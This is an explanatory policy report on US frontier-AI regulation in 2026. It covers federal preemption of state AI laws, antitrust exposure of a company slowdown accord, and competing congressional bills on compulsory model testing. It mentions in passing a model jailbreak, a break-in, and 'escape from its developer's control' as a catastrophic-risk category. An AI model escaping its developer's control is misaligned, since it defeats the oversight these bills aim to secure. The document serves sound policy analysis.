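Under the Constitution, federal laws and treaties override conflicting state laws. An executive order has that effect only if a statute or the Constitution authorizes the President to override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts reopen a murder case to comply with an international court's judgment, even though the United States had a treaty obligation to obey it.

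The order of December 2025 against state AI laws therefore mostly tells federal agencies to act. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) advised clients that the order lacks the force of law and that state laws would probably stay in effect even while the government challenged them in court. Each of the order's methods has a weakness:

- **Lawsuits.** The government can argue that state rules burden interstate commerce. That became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs whose meat is sold in California.
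- **A federal reporting standard.** The Federal Communications Commission can override state law only where Congress has given it authority. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit rejected its attempt to block state net neutrality laws after it had given up its own power to impose such rules. The commission's authority over AI developers is even less clear.
- **Conditions on grants.** Congress controls federal spending, so an agency needs a basis in the grant's own statute before it can withhold money over an unrelated AI law.

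The administration's free speech argument could also later undermine a federal reporting standard, because if California violates the First Amendment by making developers disclose safety information, the federal standard could violate it too. The government could try to distinguish the two, because SB 53 makes companies publish much of the information, whereas reports under the Defense Production Act are confidential.

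No court is known to have ruled that the December order displaces a state AI law. The Justice Department has gone furthest in Colorado, where it filed a complaint on 5 May 2026 in xAI's lawsuit against the state's AI law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 7 2026* (2026). Colorado's legislators were already rewriting the law. Federal pressure may have changed it without a ruling, though industry had also objected to it.

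### Antitrust risk for companies that cooperate

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, 11 days before the accord, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argued that the companies had agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

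The suit relies heavily on public statements. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead or help lead the other three companies, all responded favourably that day. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The Constitution protects such requests even when competitors make them together.

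The suit looks difficult to win on these facts. The plaintiffs must show an actual agreement, and the four executives who praised a proposal may only have been expressing similar opinions. The subscribers must also prove that they lost something, such as earlier access to a better model.

A signed commitment to slow down would carry much more antitrust risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Under that ruling, companies cannot justify restricting competition by saying that competition itself is unsafe.

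Courts are more lenient with technical standards, which they judge by weighing benefits to customers against harm to competition. The accord's auditors and internal controls are closer to standards, and each company can adopt them without knowing when its competitors plan to release a model. The antitrust risk grows if the companies agree on release dates or limits on training, or set a standard that only the largest firms can afford to meet. The President's signature on the accord does not protect the companies, because exemptions from antitrust law must come from Congress.

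Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and Congress has already provided one way to do so. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. An official must chair the meetings and keep a transcript, and the Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Section 708 is exempt from the Act's expiry date.

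The six signatories do not appear to have used this procedure for the accord. It could cover a shared response to models that threaten critical infrastructure, but it would be harder to justify for a general slowdown. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats gives companies narrower protection, and a stopgap funding bill extended that law only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

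## The dispute over compulsory testing in Congress and industry

Congress could settle most of these legal questions by passing a statute. By September 2026 its members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The table lists the main proposals that would go beyond voluntary review of frontier models. None had become law by 6 December 2026, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

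| Proposal | Main idea | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Private auditors with a government licence | Discussion draft, part of which became the FRONTIER Act |
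| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Licensed auditors, and emergency orders against dangerous models | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | Compulsory NSA access before release | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Compulsory safety reviews | Failed on 29 September 2026, when one senator objected |
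| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on some systems and a pause on advanced development | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence, and a court order to block a model | Not introduced, and under revision |

### The House bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. She wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the June order, they released a 269-page discussion draft with four co-sponsors from both parties (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)).

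The draft requires any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The September accord has no such rules for its auditors.

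The draft gives no agency the power to stop a release. Companies that break its transparency rules could pay up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that federal testing would stay voluntary for developers.

In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at AI model development. Supporters argue that one national standard is better for innovation than differing state laws, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) reported that the House Democrats' commission on AI found the draft inadequate. A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

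In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
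- A company with revenue above $50 million that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it complies.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also let a licensed auditor assess its safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

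The auditor of a company in the top tier must judge whether the company's measures are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could be permissive. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes if the auditor only compares expected benefits with expected losses, though many people would reject a 1% chance of such a disaster. Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could make the standard stricter.

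The FRONTIER Act also adds a power to stop a model. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer of the model Tern, has grown into the top tier, and its auditor concludes on 1 March that Tern poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

1. The auditor has 72 hours, until 4 March, to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary may suspend Tern with a provisional order, after giving Larkfield notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. An order issued on 4 March expires on 18 April.
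3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. If it begins on 18 April, it expires on 17 July, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. Larkfield can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

These orders can also restrict a model's development or its use inside the company, so the government can act before a release. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

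The bill also limits the government, because these orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Commerce would have had to show that the jailbreak of Fable 5 threatened harm on that scale, or argue that its export controls had a different purpose.

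### The Senate bills

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing. Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, and would fine companies that do not comply at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

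Mark Warner's July 2026 bill is closer to a compulsory version of the June order. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models that perform very well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST would determine which capabilities meet that description. Operators of critical infrastructure could also test a model against their own systems before its public release.

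The NSA could then send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. Before fining a company that skips the checkpoint, the Attorney General would give it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access to it. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. The minimum for three weeks would be $2.1 million, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

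Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called the talks the most likely route to legislation that year but reported that senators disagreed about how far to go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

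That day Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the separate bill for mandatory safety reviews. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Because the Senate never voted, the episode does not show how many senators supported the bill. Also on 29 September, six companies signed the accord with Trump, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

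### The Anthropic draft and its critics

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

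Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically examine developers and their frontier models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out two large differences. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Commerce would also have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would not have to defer to either Commerce or the evaluators.

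Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft requires the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, the federal rules should at least be able to change over time.

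Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legal language at the request of policymakers. The draft left out newer ideas about slowing AI development because Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

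Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. A court had found that the Pentagon retaliated against it, and the June directive on its models gave no details of the danger. The FRONTIER Act also provides for court review, but only after the government has acted. A mistaken order under that bill could keep a safe model off the market while its developer challenges the order, whereas Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model available while the government argues its case. The second mistake could kill people, which is a reason to let the government act first if its order expires quickly. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

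### The Sanders and Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar do not think testing is enough. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. The magazine also reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek.

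Unlike a test before release, a ban could stop a system that becomes dangerous while its developer is still building it. But officials would need a way to tell whether a system had the forbidden traits, so a ban would also depend on evaluation.

The next table compares the proposals on who tests and who can stop a release.

| Proposal | Who must be tested | By whom | For what | Who may stop a release |
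|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Compliance with their safety frameworks, and whether those are adequate | No agency, though a court could order a company to obey the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies in the top two tiers, with the fullest assessment for the top one | Auditors licensed by Commerce | Compliance, and whether catastrophic risk is acceptable | Secretary of Commerce, temporarily and subject to court review |
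| Secure A.I. Development Act | Providers of models with seriously dangerous capabilities | NSA | Security threats | Nobody, once the NSA has had access for 21 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Evaluators who certify themselves | Catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Anyone building a forbidden system | The ban does not depend on a safety test | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | The statute itself bans the system |

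### What company leaders proposed

By September several company leaders were asking for regulation, while Trump and Congress held back (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Under his plan, a developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

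Both the June order and Warner's July bill bring testers in shortly before a release, a weakness that resident evaluators could address. American nuclear power plants already have resident government inspectors. A resident evaluator at OpenAI might have heard the staff's security concerns before the Hugging Face break-in.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

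The yardstick they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2. Developers can calculate perplexity during training with little computation, which makes it attractive as an early warning.

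Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but he objected to perplexity as the measure. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limits on it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity might therefore help decide when to test a model, but it could not replace the tests.

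David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can benefit from strict rules if their smaller competitors cannot afford to comply, so a company's request for regulation does not show that the regulation is in the public interest.

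### Delay and competition with China

Trump cited America's lead over China when he declined to sign the draft order in May, and Sacks had reportedly made the same argument to him. A compulsory NSA review could reduce American companies' lead, because Chinese developers would not have to wait for one. Warner argues that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race (PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026)).

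The available figures support Warner's position on short reviews. CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, and AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. Warner's 21 days are less than a tenth of an eight-month lead and about a sixth of a four-month one. A developer can also keep training its next model during those 21 days, so delays to successive releases need not accumulate.

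Amodei's wait could set a company back more because it would slow development itself. Two waits of 60 to 90 days in a year would total four to six months, about as long as the lead AISI estimated. The company would lose less time than that because it could keep working with its older models, but the objection about China still has more force here than against a review just before release.

American companies have also had delays without a testing law. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June, and OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before the public received it. Fortune (2026) reported that the five Democratic senators who asked the White House about its standards also complained of its "unpredictable approach". A fixed deadline would at least let companies plan.

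The government would need enough testers to meet a fixed deadline. American companies had released six models in the three months before the June order. If each needed a 21-day review, the reviews would total 126 days in a period of about 90 days, so testers would sometimes have to examine two or more models at once.

### Cost, open models and capture

Cruz is a leading critic of the cost of compulsory testing. At a Senate hearing, he warned that AI laws could burden "startups, developers, and AI users with heavy compliance costs", and he compared official guidance documents to "something out of Orwell" (IAPP).

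Small companies have little to fear from the House bills. Spending $1 billion on AI brings a company into the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, and even if an audit cost $5 million a year, three years of audits would equal 1.5% of that amount. Commerce could raise the thresholds as computing becomes cheaper. But under the revenue test, a lab that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing would not need a safety framework or an audit, even though its models could be dangerous during development.

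Cruz's criticism applies better to Warner's July bill. The bill sets no minimum size, so a small company whose model was unusually good at virology would have to give the NSA the model's weights and could face the same minimum daily fine as Google. Small companies' models might be as dangerous as anyone else's, so it would be better for the government to pay for the testing and help these companies comply than for Congress to exempt them.

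To avoid a fine, a company that misses the deadline must show that it has withdrawn its model, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The fine applies to a model the company "controls", and that wording might protect the developer, though a court would have to decide. That uncertainty could discourage a small developer from publishing its weights.

These details weaken the argument that compulsory testing must entrench the largest companies, at least for the House bills. Altman and Brockman's limits might help smaller rivals, who could catch up while a larger company was held at a limit. That would depend on how expensive it was to prove that safeguards were adequate.

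There is better evidence for another kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them. Anthropic's draft would let developers choose evaluators who need no licence, and would prevent Commerce from setting standards for them. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

### What compulsory testing would catch

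No developer is publicly known to have refused testing under the June order, which supports Sacks's view that the leading companies cooperate anyway. But the scheme is only a few months old, and a developer could refuse without announcing it. The administration's framework also exempts open models. A law could require American developers of these models to submit to testing, but would be difficult to enforce against a Chinese company that posts its weights online.

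Compulsory testing alone would not be enough. Testing under Warner's 21-day rule, like testing under the June order, would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act would have had a better chance of preventing it or revealing it early, because it covers internal use and gives auditors access to company records. Daniel Ho of Stanford has said that testing before release is "important, but it is not enough" and urged lawmakers to combine it with reports of problems that occur later (Biometric Update). Such reports could reveal faults that appear only after millions of people have used a model.

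Critics think voluntary review reassures people more than it should, because companies decide whether to take part, the findings stay secret and a bad result doesn't require any action. A weak law could have a similar effect. Hashim fears that Anthropic's bill would use up the political will for a stronger one. Warner's July bill would make testing compulsory but still let a company release a model that the NSA considered dangerous.

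A law would also need a capable evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations. Under the proposal, a developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. If CAISI spent half of that on staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, it could employ 125 people, at least four times the German Marshall Fund's estimate of its current full-time staff.
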